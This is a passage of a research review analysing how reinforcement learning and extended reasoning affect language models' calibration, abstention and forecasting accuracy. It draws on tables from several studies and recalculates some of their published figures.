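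| Further training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, vote among the most confident 10% of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| GRPO | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

The first column shows how well the model's confidence before its first word predicts whether it will solve the problem. After GRPO, the prediction was worse than chance because the model tended to start out more confident on problems it went on to fail. Li and colleagues infer that it had become worse at judging difficulty. But reversing the confidence ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, so confidence still carried information about success. The measure also comes from a single token, and may reflect how the model opens its solutions more than how difficult the problem is for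 it.

Once the solutions were complete, the GRPO version had the most useful confidence of the four. Its confidence was almost the same for right and wrong solutions at first, then diverged as the model committed to an approach. Keeping only the most confident tenth of its solutions raised accuracy by 5.4 points, while the same filter lowered accuracy for the supervised and distilled versions.

This result seems to conflict with Ma and colleagues' finding that AUROC fell after GRPO, but the two groups measured different things. Li and colleagues averaged how concentrated the model's probabilities were over a whole solution, including many points where it could have continued differently. Those probabilities can contain information about the model's errors even if its stated confidence is 95% for every answer.

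### Questions outside the training domain

Accuracy usually improves less outside the trained domain, so it offsets less of any rise in confidence. After HotpotQA training, Damani and colleagues' model was about 7 points more confident on the other subjects but only 0.6 points more accurate, and its ECE rose by 6 points. The table gives accuracy and ECE for individual test sets, and asterisks mark the trained domain.

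| Test set | Base model | After HotpotQA | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 13.5%, 0.81 | 12.4%, 0.88 | 15.2%, 0.84 |
| TriviaQA | 57.8%, 0.37 | 62.2%, 0.38 | 58.3%, 0.43 |
| CommonsenseQA | 88.6%, 0.00 | 90.8%, 0.09 | 89.3%, 0.13 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 39.5%, 0.51 | 39.5%, 0.60 | 50.0%, 0.53 |
| HotpotQA | 39.7%, 0.53 | 63.0%, 0.37* | 49.7%, 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 46.8%, 0.49 | 38.6%, 0.61 | 59.2%, 0.43* |
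| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5%, 0.22 | 80.1%, 0.20 | 90.6%, 0.05* |

The clearest case is GPQA, where training on HotpotQA raised the model's ECE from 0.51 to 0.60 but left its accuracy at 39.5%. Harder questions can't explain the rise, because the questions were the same and the model got just as many right. On MATH-500, by contrast, most of the worsening in calibration came from an 8-point fall in accuracy.

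About nine-tenths of the final calibration error on other subjects predates RLVR. The base model's average ECE on them was 0.45 in the mathematics comparison and 0.40 in the HotpotQA comparison, and training added 0.04 and 0.06 respectively. The base model had a perfect calibration score on CommonsenseQA only because it stated roughly 90% confidence on almost everything and happened to get 89% of that test right.

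Even the 4 to 6 points may not be an effect of training, because the researchers asked the two models for their confidence in different ways. They told the base model at the start to analyse its confidence and state it with its answer, but asked the RLVR model for a number only after it had finished. When they instead prompted the HotpotQA-trained model to write an analysis of its uncertainty, its average off-domain ECE fell from 0.46 to 0.39, just below the base model's 0.40. That prompt was more detailed than the base model's, so this comparison isn't fair either, but the wording of the request mattered about as much as the training.

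The effect also nearly disappeared with other starting models. After the same HotpotQA training, off-domain ECE stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B-Instruct and rose from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. Both models seem to have become 3 or 4 points more confident, but accuracy rose by about 3 points, which offset most of that increase.

The rise in ECE from 0.45 to 0.49 after mathematics training may not involve any increase in overconfidence, though it looks like the best evidence that such training causes overconfidence elsewhere. A model that stated 100% confidence in every answer would have an ECE equal to its share of wrong answers, and overconfidence alone can't push ECE any higher. The trained model's ECE was higher than that on four of the five off-domain sets. On GPQA, for example, half of its answers were wrong but its ECE was 0.53. Some right answers must therefore have come with very low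 confidence, perhaps because the model wrote its number in an unexpected format. Allowing for this, the trained model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by at most about 45 percentage points off-domain, and the base model's figure was probably much the same.

Yaldiz and colleagues found better calibration after GRPO than before on two off-domain sets, OpenBookQA and XSTest, but both closely resemble the training tasks. OpenBookQA is another multiple-choice test, and XSTest also asks the model to label prompts as safe or unsafe. The accuracy gains carried over to both sets, which was enough to lower ECE. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, calibration on other subjects worsened after HotpotQA training, while accuracy on them barely improved.

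Reinforcement learning changes refusal rates more than it changes stated probabilities. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) tested models on mathematics problems that can't be solved from the information given, and found that standard reinforcement fine-tuning could reduce refusal rates by more than 80%. This fits the idea that models learn to treat every question as having an answer. But answering more often isn't the same as being overconfident, and because the unanswerable problems were in mathematics, the result is little evidence of how models behave in other subjects.

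The support for claim 2, that RLVR also raises overconfidence off-domain, is therefore modest. The one clear rise came after HotpotQA training, but other starting models did not reproduce it and a different prompt could remove it. All of the off-domain questions in these experiments also have answer keys, and none of the five experiments in the first table tested forecasts, diagnoses or policy questions. They show the effect of changing the subject, but don't test cases where the evidence is disputed or the outcome is still unknown.

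### Comparing subjects at equal accuracy

Claim 3 was that overconfidence rises more outside the training domain than harder questions alone would explain. None of these researchers matched trained and untrained subject areas for difficulty, but Damani and colleagues' results include a few pairs of test sets where a model happened to be about equally accurate on both.

| Trained on | Set from the trained domain | Off-domain set |
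|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA: 63.0% right, ECE 0.37 | TriviaQA: 62.2% right, ECE 0.38 |
| Mathematics | MATH-500: 59.2% right, ECE 0.43 | TriviaQA: 58.3% right, ECE 0.43 |
| Mathematics | GSM8K: 90.6% right, ECE 0.05 | CommonsenseQA: 89.3% right, ECE 0.13 |

In the first two pairs, the model was calibrated at least as well off-domain as on the kind of question it had trained on. The third pair had a gap of 8 points. Overconfidence can't explain all of that gap, since only 10.7% of the CommonsenseQA answers were wrong. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by at most about 8 points on CommonsenseQA and at most 5 on GSM8K.

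Because the model states nearly 100% confidence whatever the question, the first two pairs were almost certain to match closely. The match doesn't support claim 3, but it isn't strong evidence against it, because stated confidence could hardly have been any higher off-domain.

The base model was already in nearly the same position, with only a faint link between confidence and difficulty. Its accuracy ranged from 13.5% to 88.6% across the seven sets in the larger table, while its average confidence seems to have stayed between about 89% and 96%. RLVR could hardly weaken that link further. A fair test would start with a model that is noticeably less confident on questions it tends to get wrong, train it on mathematics alone, and check whether it is still less confident on such questions in other subjects.

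## Comparisons of released reasoning and non-reasoning models

Released models vary more in confidence than the models in the training experiments. Several developers publish reasoning and non-reasoning versions of the same model, but comparisons of these versions seem to contradict one another. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found the reasoning versions better calibrated in almost every setting. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) found the reasoning versions less likely to decline unanswerable questions. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were overconfident, and sometimes became more so the longer they reasoned.

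### Stated confidence in matched pairs

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with chat versions from the same four model families. Each model had to answer 1,000 questions from each of six sets and, after each answer, choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" (0–10%) to "almost certain" (90–100%). Two of the sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, test factual recall, where reasoning adds little accuracy. The other four were the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of SuperGPQA and MMLU-Pro, two collections of hard multiple-choice questions.

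| Chat version → reasoning version | TriviaQA: accuracy | TriviaQA: ECE | NonambigQA: accuracy | NonambigQA: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 |

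All three reasoning versions answered fewer NonambigQA questions correctly, so better accuracy can't explain their lower ECE. Their estimated average confidence, calculated as accuracy plus ECE as in the training experiments, fell by 7 to 13 points.

Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning model scored better than its non-reasoning counterpart on every calibration measure in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. Their full results show 32, because R1-Distill-Qwen had a slightly higher ECE than Qwen2.5 on the MMLU-Pro mathematics questions (0.105 versus 0.094). The figures for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 with thinking on, are identical to three decimals on all six sets, which looks like a copying error.

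How confidence is asked for matters more than either error. When the researchers asked for a plain probability instead of one of ten levels, the reasoning models' advantage in ECE on NonambigQA mostly vanished. EXAONE-Deep still did slightly better than its chat version, R1-Distill-Qwen and Qwen3 were about level with theirs, and GLM-Z1 did worse (0.306, compared with 0.217 for GLM-4). But AUROC rose in all eight comparisons on the two recall sets, by 0.05 to 0.15. The more robust finding is therefore that reasoning models' stated confidence discriminates between right and wrong answers better than chat models' does.

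### Mathematics and other subjects at equal accuracy

These results also allow a test of claim 3, that models are more overconfident off-domain than harder questions alone would make them. Five of the reasoning models happened to be about as accurate on SuperGPQA mathematics as on the non-mathematical part of MMLU-Pro.

| Reasoning model | Mathematics: accuracy, ECE | Other subjects: accuracy, ECE |
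|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 59.2%, 0.115 | 64.6%, 0.039 |
| OR1-Preview | 64.2%, 0.088 | 66.8%, 0.030 |
| QwQ | 65.8%, 0.118 | 64.8%, 0.137 |
| GLM-Z1 | 66.9%, 0.112 | 66.9%, 0.124 |
| EXAONE-Deep | 57.1%, 0.205 | 58.0%, 0.191 |

Average ECE was 0.13 in mathematics and 0.10 in the other subjects, the opposite of what claim 3 predicts. This test is more informative than the similar one with Damani and colleagues' model, whose stated confidence was nearly 100% on every question. GLM gives the clearest comparison because its chat version, like its reasoning version, was about equally accurate in mathematics and the other subjects. In mathematics, ECE fell from 0.208 with GLM-4 to 0.112 with GLM-Z1. In the other subjects, it fell from 0.250 to 0.124.

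The other subjects were still academic, with multiple-choice questions and settled answers, and the developers may have trained the models on similar material. A model could therefore be well calibrated on these questions and still be badly overconfident on a policy question, such as one about a rent cap.

### The effect of thinking before answering

A reasoning model and its chat version differ in their training and in whether they think at length before answering. Qwen3-32B lets researchers isolate the effect of thinking, because they can switch it off without changing the model's weights. Yoon and colleagues tested both modes, with confidence levels described in words alone. On NonambigQA, thinking barely changed accuracy (51.0% without, 51.6% with) but lowered ECE from 0.370 to 0.246 and raised AUROC from 0.600 to 0.710.

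Putting three examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning in the prompt also improved the calibration of ordinary chat models. GLM-4's ECE on NonambigQA fell from 0.338 to 0.126, while the ECE of Qwen2.5 and EXAONE-3.5 fell by only 0.04 to 0.05.

To find out which part of the reasoning mattered, the researchers removed parts of R1-Distill-Qwen's chains of thought and had the model answer again from what was left. GPT-4.1 did the more delicate editing. These are the results on NonambigQA:

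| Chain of thought | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.1% | 0.195 | 0.749 |
| Without the passage about confidence | 49.4% | 0.187 | 0.718 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 50.0% | 0.262 | 0.784 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 50.0% | 0.341 | 0.728 |
| None | 45.7% | 0.359 | 0.618 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that considering alternatives matters most. But in their published example, the text without alternatives also has no hedges and is much shorter. Removing the hedges alone produced almost half of the increase in ECE. Some of the benefit may therefore come from wording, with the model giving a lower confidence number after writing "I'm not 100% certain".

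### Longer reasoning

Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five question sets, but included no non-reasoning models. The models' stated confidence was typically above 85%, even for wrong answers. This is consistent with the results for matched pairs, where the reasoning versions were also overconfident on NonambigQA, though less so than the chat versions.

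Mei and colleagues also varied the amount of reasoning for Claude and o3-mini. Going from low to high effort improved calibration on average. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, which tests obscure facts, accuracy rose only a little and ECE rose by much more. Among questions that the models got wrong at every effort level, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. ECE equals average confidence when every answer is wrong, so the same rise would appear if a model had become more confident in all its answers, including the correct ones.

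Other experiments also disagree. *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) used tasks with several valid solutions and found that models lowered their confidence on harder tasks when they reasoned at length, but not when they reasoned briefly. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that longer reasoning can raise confidence faster than accuracy, but restricts the claim to small models and trick questions. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash estimated the confidence that climate scientists had assigned to statements in United Nations climate reports. Its estimates were 6% too high with no thinking and 21.3% too high with a thinking budget of 384 tokens. This experiment tests how well a model judges experts' confidence, which is a different skill from judging its own answers.

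Longer reasoning seems to improve calibration when it helps the model find the answer, but on questions of pure recall it may only make the model more confident in a guess. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes a question that gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, declined to answer at low reasoning effort. With more effort, its reasoning moved from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005", and the answer was wrong.

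### Declining to answer

AbstentionBench instead measures whether models abstain when a question can't be answered. Its 20 datasets contain more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, including questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. One example is how much prednisone to give a dog that needs 5 mg per kilogram, when the dog's weight isn't given. A model counts as abstaining if, in its final response, it declines to answer, asks for the missing detail or expresses uncertainty. A small language model marked the responses and agreed with human labels on about 88% of a sample.

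Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, with the chat models they were built from. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, and the drop extended to mathematics and science. Their chains of thought often included doubts that their final answers left out.

Both reasoning models learned by imitating chains of thought written by DeepSeek-R1 and did not go through RLVR themselves, so the 24% is at best an indirect effect of R1's reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 family of open models is a more direct test because its developers released a version after each stage of training: supervised fine-tuning, preference training with DPO, and RLVR on mathematics and on instructions that a program can check. Abstention improved on most kinds of question during the first two stages, then fell after RLVR.

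*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning and chat versions from six model families. The reasoning models were better at answering answerable questions than at declining unanswerable ones, while the chat models showed the opposite pattern. Some of this difference could come from reasoning models giving better answers rather than declining less often. The reasoning models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their chain of thought, then kept reasoning.

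*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) compared 13 models with thinking on and off, changing nothing else. The 300 questions covered features added to the video game Minecraft after a cut-off date, so that the models would lack the facts. Thinking significantly reduced correct abstention in eight models, by 14 points on average, and increased it in none. With thinking on, the models more often denied that the feature existed instead of admitting that they didn't know. Qwen3-32B, for example, said that copper horse armor wasn't a real item and would therefore give 0 points of protection, when it gives 4. The result changes if such denials count as abstentions, but it is reasonable to count them as failures, since a model can't know what was added after its knowledge ends. When the models could consult an older version of the game's documentation, the effect of thinking varied by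 model.

*TRAPSBench* (2026) tested models on unanswerable questions about videos. Thinking improved abstention by 4 to 13 points in one pair of model versions and reduced it in another, so reasoning doesn't always reduce abstention, and the effect may depend on how developers train the reasoning.

### Confident errors at each stage of training

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model at the same stages on 22,267 trivia and other factual questions. They counted the wrong answers to which the model assigned a probability of at least 95%. The last column is calculated from their figures.

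| Stage | Confident and wrong | Confident and right | Share of confident answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63 (0.28%) | 6.49% | 4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 258 (1.16%) | 13.25% | 8% |
| DPO | 621 (2.79%) | 21.29% | 12% |
| RLVR | 852 (3.83%) | 24.62% | 13% |

RLVR increased the number of confident errors by 37%, even though its rewards covered mathematics and instruction following, not factual recall. Confident correct answers rose by 16%. The RLVR version gave about 970 more confident answers than the DPO version, and the increase in errors equals 24% of that difference. This is some of the most direct evidence for claim 2, that RLVR raises overconfidence outside the domains it rewarded. However, 71% of the increase in confident errors over the base model came before RLVR.

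The 95% threshold is also less demanding than it sounds, because Huang and colleagues measured confidence as the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities. Answers averaged about three tokens, and three tokens at 95% each have a joint probability of only 86%, which is close to the share of its confident answers that the RLVR version got right. The figures come from a single training lineage and vary within the paper, with the same base model making 38 confident errors in one comparison and 63 in another. They do not cover stated confidence or answers given after a long chain of thought.

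Chat formatting also complicates these comparisons, because base models receive plain text, while chat models normally receive text with markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Huang and colleagues tested three other models with and without the chat format.

| Model | Base | Chat version, chat format | Chat version, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
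| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

They attribute most of the rise in confident errors to changes in the models' weights, but plain-text prompts removed 49%, 85% and 66% of that rise. Even the plain-text comparison wasn't quite fair, because the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the chat versions' prompt had none.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that the chat format had a much smaller effect. In six open models, the training that turns a base model into a chat model raised ECE on multiple-choice questions by 13.1 points on average, and the chat format added only 2.7. They measured calibration across all levels of confidence, whereas Huang and colleagues counted only extreme errors, which a modest shift in probabilities can make much more common.

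The format has a larger effect when a model has to judge an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question with one of its four options as the answer, placed either in the user's message or in the model's own earlier reply. When the answer was in the model's reply, average confidence was 18 points higher if they asked for a percentage and 27 points higher if they used a verbal scale. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, at 11 and 22 points. The models had not chosen most of these answers, because the researchers assigned every option in turn. Measured overconfidence therefore depends partly on whether a study asks for confidence in the same conversation as the answer or presents the answer in a new one.

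### Overconfidence about code

Models should be well calibrated about programming if their overconfidence comes mainly from being outside domains with exact feedback. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested this with 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, where tasks require changes to about four files on average. One copy of a model wrote each repair, and other copies estimated the chance that it would pass the tests, either before the work began or after seeing the result.

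| Model | Actual success | Predicted before | Predicted after | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 73% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 77% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 0.55 |

After seeing the repair, the models were overconfident by 34 to 55 points and could barely tell good repairs from bad ones. Estimates made partway through the work were no more useful. Claude's estimates fell from 58% to 17% as the work went on, by roughly the same amount whether the repair ultimately succeeded or failed.

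The tasks were hard, so the hard-easy effect would predict considerable overconfidence in any subject. The models that made the estimates could read the code but not run it, so they lacked the kind of check that had supplied feedback in training. Trust in their own work doesn't explain the result. In a smaller test with 25 tasks, GPT's estimates were 74% for its own repairs and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's were 72% for its own and 91% for GPT's. Kaddour and colleagues show that practice with a verifier does not by itself produce calibrated estimates, even about the kind of work the verifier checks. This is consistent with a reward that depends only on the answer and not on the probability attached to it.

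### Thinking, training and the choice of measure

The findings conflict less once thinking is separated from training and each measure has its own column.

| What changes | Stated confidence | Token probability | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking, with the same weights | Better discrimination; lower ECE on some scales (Yoon and colleagues) | Close to 1 once the chain of thought contains the answer (Yaldiz and colleagues) | Lower in 8 of 13 models (Thakur and colleagues) |
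| RLVR | A few points higher in small models (Damani and colleagues) | More confident errors in recall (Huang and colleagues) | Lower in Tülu 3 (Kirichenko and colleagues) |

Thinking can thus make a model's stated confidence more reliable even if training has sharpened its token probabilities. Token probability is also a poor guide to a reasoning model's uncertainty. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that token probability separates right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does in non-reasoning models, but that stated confidence did better in four of seven cases with reasoning models.

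Thinking alone also reduced abstention, so it would be too simple to conclude that thinking helps and training harms. Abstention depends on how confident the model is and on how low its confidence must be before it declines to answer. Calibration concerns only the model's confidence.

| Invented example | Declined | Answered | Stated confidence | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 60 | 40 | 90% | 12 | 28 |
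| With thinking | 20 | 80 | 30% | 20 | 60 |

Thinking cuts the model's overconfidence from 60 points to 5, but the model declines to answer a third as often and gives more than twice as many wrong answers. Yoon and colleagues would have recorded this as an improvement, while Kirichenko and colleagues would have recorded it as a change for the worse. Plain RLVR encourages this pattern because it never penalizes a guess.

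*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* measured both stated confidence and abstention in the same models, and found that stated confidence tracked the decision to answer or decline more closely than it tracked whether the answer was right. But Yoon and colleagues measured only stated confidence, while Kirichenko and colleagues and Thakur and colleagues measured only abstention, so their results can't show whether thinking changes real models as it does in the example. The gap between the two measures matters because users rarely ask for a percentage. If a model expresses low confidence only when asked for a number, the person asking about the dog's prednisone sees a definite dose.

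## Calibration in forecasting

Nearly all the questions in the experiments so far had settled answers when the models saw them, but forecasting questions don't. If someone asks in March who will win an election in November, no program can mark the reply at the time, and no chain of thought can prove the answer. By December the winner is known, and the forecast can be scored. This makes forecasting the best natural test of how reasoning models behave without a verifier, because the outcomes needed to measure calibration become available later.

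Forecasting has two other advantages as a test of calibration. A model can't have memorized an event that happened after its training ended, whereas several models seem to have memorized the life tables behind LifeEval. Even a perfect forecaster would also be unsure about many of these questions, so a model that treated every question as having one derivable answer would give too many probabilities close to 0 or 100%.

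The feedback is slow and noisy, but it isn't absent. How noisy it is depends on the number of questions. If a model gets a share $a$ of $n$ independent questions right, the 95% margin of error is roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

At 65% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way for 300 questions and 17 points for 30. The margin is wider if outcomes are related, as with several races on one election night. Test questions need a near deadline and an outcome that nobody disputes, which rules out much of what people want to know about the future.

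### Five models on a prediction market

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) introduced KalshiBench, a test built from questions on Kalshi, an American prediction market where traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. Nel sampled 300 questions that resolved in October and November 2025, mostly about sports, politics, entertainment and companies. He gave five models each question with its resolution criteria and instructed them to reason first, answer "yes" or "no", and give a number from 0 to 100. He also instructed them to be calibrated.

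The models got 64 to 69% of the questions right, compared with the 60% that always answering "no" would have scored. ECE ranged from 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 to 0.395 for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. Only Claude had a better Brier score than a forecaster who gave every event the 40% base rate. Nel reports that when GPT-5.2 was most confident, at 96% on average, it was right 34% of the time.

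GPT-5.2 also wrote about 2 million tokens, compared with Claude's 138,000. Nel concludes that more reasoning makes calibration worse, and suggests that a long chain of thought may accumulate arguments for the model's first guess.

### Confidence in "yes" or in the answer

An accuracy of 34% on yes-or-no questions is suspiciously low, because a model could do much better by reversing its answers. The prompt asked for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", so a model that was sure of "no" should have given a low number. GPT-5.2 answered "no" 231 times but gave only one number below 50. It almost certainly reported its confidence in whichever answer it gave, so a correct "no" at 95% confidence was scored as a 95% forecast of "yes".

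Nel's other figures support this reading. The 34% comes from a table that sorts forecasts by confidence. For GPT-5.2, the table's "accuracy" column adds up to 121 of 300 questions, which is the number that resolved "yes", but the model answered 196 correctly. Nel separately reports that 27.7% of GPT-5.2's answers above 90% confidence were wrong, so about 72% were right. The gap between confidence and accuracy was therefore about 24 points, not 62.

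The other models followed the instruction to varying degrees. In the table below, overconfidence is average confidence in the chosen answer minus accuracy. In Nel's averages, a 20% chance of "yes" already counts as 80% confidence in "no".

| Model | "No" answers | Numbers below 50% | Published ECE | Overconfidence | Published Brier | Recalculated Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 191 | 177 | 0.120 | +4.5 points | 0.227 | 0.22 |
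| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 204 | 42 | 0.284 | +9.4 | 0.339 | 0.22 |
| Kimi-K2 | 211 | 70 | 0.298 | +12.3 | 0.347 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 231 | 1 | 0.395 | +14.8 | 0.433 | 0.25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 228 | 117 | 0.297 | +16.0 | 0.346 | 0.26 |

The last column is an estimate from the published tables. If $c$ is confidence in the chosen answer and $y$ is 1 when that answer is right, the Brier score expands to

$$\text{Brier} = \overline{c^2} - 2\,\overline{cy} + \bar y, \qquad \overline{cy} = \bar c - (1-\bar y)\,\bar c_{\text{wrong}}.$$

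Nel reports average confidence for all answers ($\bar c$) and for wrong ones ($\bar c_{\text{wrong}}$), and the sorted forecasts approximate $\overline{c^2}$ well. For GPT-5.2, the result is 0.66 − 2 × 0.53 + 0.65 = 0.25. The same approximation applied to Nel's reading of the numbers gives 0.431, almost exactly the published 0.433.

The models' forecasts were mediocre. Always giving the base rate scores 0.24. Claude and DeepSeek did slightly better than that, Kimi did about the same, and the other two did slightly worse. The models' confidence was also a poor guide to which answers were right, averaging only 2 to 7 points higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

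All five models were still overconfident on average, although Claude's overconfidence of 4.5 points was within the margin of error. In the experiments that Juslin and colleagues collected, people were overconfident by 5 to 10 points on questions this hard. GPT-5.2 and Qwen3 were somewhat more overconfident than that.

Claude mostly followed the instruction, so a calibration curve makes sense for its forecasts:

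| Claude's stated chance of "yes" | Forecasts | Average forecast | Share that resolved "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 68 | 10% | 19% |
| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% |
| Above 80% | 36 | 91% | 69% |

Its forecasts were too extreme at both ends, especially the top. But the top row contains only 36 forecasts, so its true share could plausibly be 15 points higher or lower.

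The same confusion probably affects *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (Karkar and Chopra, 2025), which asked four models for a yes-or-no answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then scored the confidence as the probability of "yes". On 25 geopolitical questions, GPT-4.1 was right 88% of the time but had a Brier score of 0.40. If its numbers had been probabilities of "yes" that agreed with its answers, the score could not have exceeded 0.34, because each right answer would have scored at most 0.25 and each wrong one at most 1. The paper's examples include a "no" at 0.34 and another "no" at 0.85, and it describes the second as highly confident. This makes the calibration figures unreliable but doesn't affect the accuracy figures.

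### More reasoning on the same questions

With the corrected numbers, the three models that Nel lists as having extended or enhanced reasoning (GPT-5.2, Qwen3 and Kimi) are still the most overconfident, so the correction alone doesn't overturn Nel's conclusion. But the models come from different companies and differ in much more than how long they reason. Nel prompted all five models to reason before answering and didn't test any of them both with and without extended reasoning, so the comparison can't show how reasoning affects calibration.

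The forecasting platform Metaculus has run a better comparison. Its *FutureEval* benchmark combines a leaderboard of models given a fixed prompt, tournaments for bots built by outside developers, and forecasts by professionals. *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026) describes a Metaculus tournament from January to April 2026 with 297 scored questions. Metaculus entered 65 of its own bots, which used the same prompt with different models. Eight of those models appeared in both a standard and a higher-reasoning version.

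The higher-reasoning version scored better in all eight pairs. GPT-5.1, for example, averaged 11.3 points with high reasoning effort and 4.6 at the standard setting. If reasoning made no difference, the chance of eight wins out of eight would be 0.4%, though Wilson notes that the pairs aren't independent because all the models answered the same questions.

The scores are based on the logarithm of the probability a bot gave to the actual outcome, which is a proper scoring rule. The forecasts became better overall, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that long reasoning mainly makes a model overconfident. More reasoning could still have harmed calibration if it improved discrimination by more.

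### Too confident or too cautious

For 1,367 events, *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) gave models current market prices and, unlike KalshiBench, recent news reports. It asked directly for the probability of each possible outcome, so there was no separate yes-or-no answer to confuse with the probability, as there was in KalshiBench. The stronger models had ECEs of 0.05 or less, and the weaker ones between 0.06 and 0.2.

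Those results make calibration look easier than it is. A model that repeats the market price is about as well calibrated as the market. The events also had an average of 53 possible outcomes, such as the teams that might win a basketball championship. Most were obvious long shots, so a model can be well calibrated on them by giving each a very low probability.

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) reports similar calibration for three models of different kinds, and also gives a human baseline.

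| Forecaster | Brier | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human baseline | 0.061 | 0.055 | 0.958 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.661 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.157 | 0.119 | 0.655 |

Llama 3.3, an ordinary chat model, had about the same ECE as the other two. A statistical correction reduced Claude's ECE to 0.034, lower than the human figure, but its Brier score was still 0.129. Most of Claude's disadvantage therefore came from discrimination, meaning that it was much worse than people at telling which events would happen.

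*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system in which several AI agents search for information and combine their findings into one probability. The paper says that language models are underconfident, hedging towards 50%, and suggests that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, may be the cause. Nel suggests that the same kind of training could cause overconfidence by rewarding answers that sound sure. Neither source reports an experiment that isolates the effect of this training.

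The system corrects for hedging by moving its final probabilities away from 50%. One common version of this correction is

$$\hat p = \sigma\!\left(\sqrt{3}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

which turns 70% into 81% and 90% into 98%. It should improve the Brier score if the forecasts are much too cautious. When *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied it to the average forecasts of a group of models, however, the Brier score rose from 0.1517 to 0.1542. Those forecasts may have been well calibrated already, or only slightly too cautious. Models don't seem to share one error that a fixed correction would fix.

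Averaging could explain part of the disagreement. Suppose four runs of a model give 95%, 95%, 60% and 50%. Their average is 75%, so the combined forecast looks cautious even if some of the individual runs were overconfident. For $K$ forecasts $p_k$ with average $\bar p$,

$$(\bar p - y)^2 = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-y)^2 - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (p_k-\bar p)^2.$$

The Brier score of an averaged forecast equals the average Brier score of the individual forecasts minus their variance. Averaging several runs can therefore score better than a typical run without making any single run better calibrated. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, averaging ten Llama forecasts lowered expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.119 to 0.099, while averaging three Claude forecasts lowered it only from 0.104 to 0.100.

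### Bots against professional forecasters

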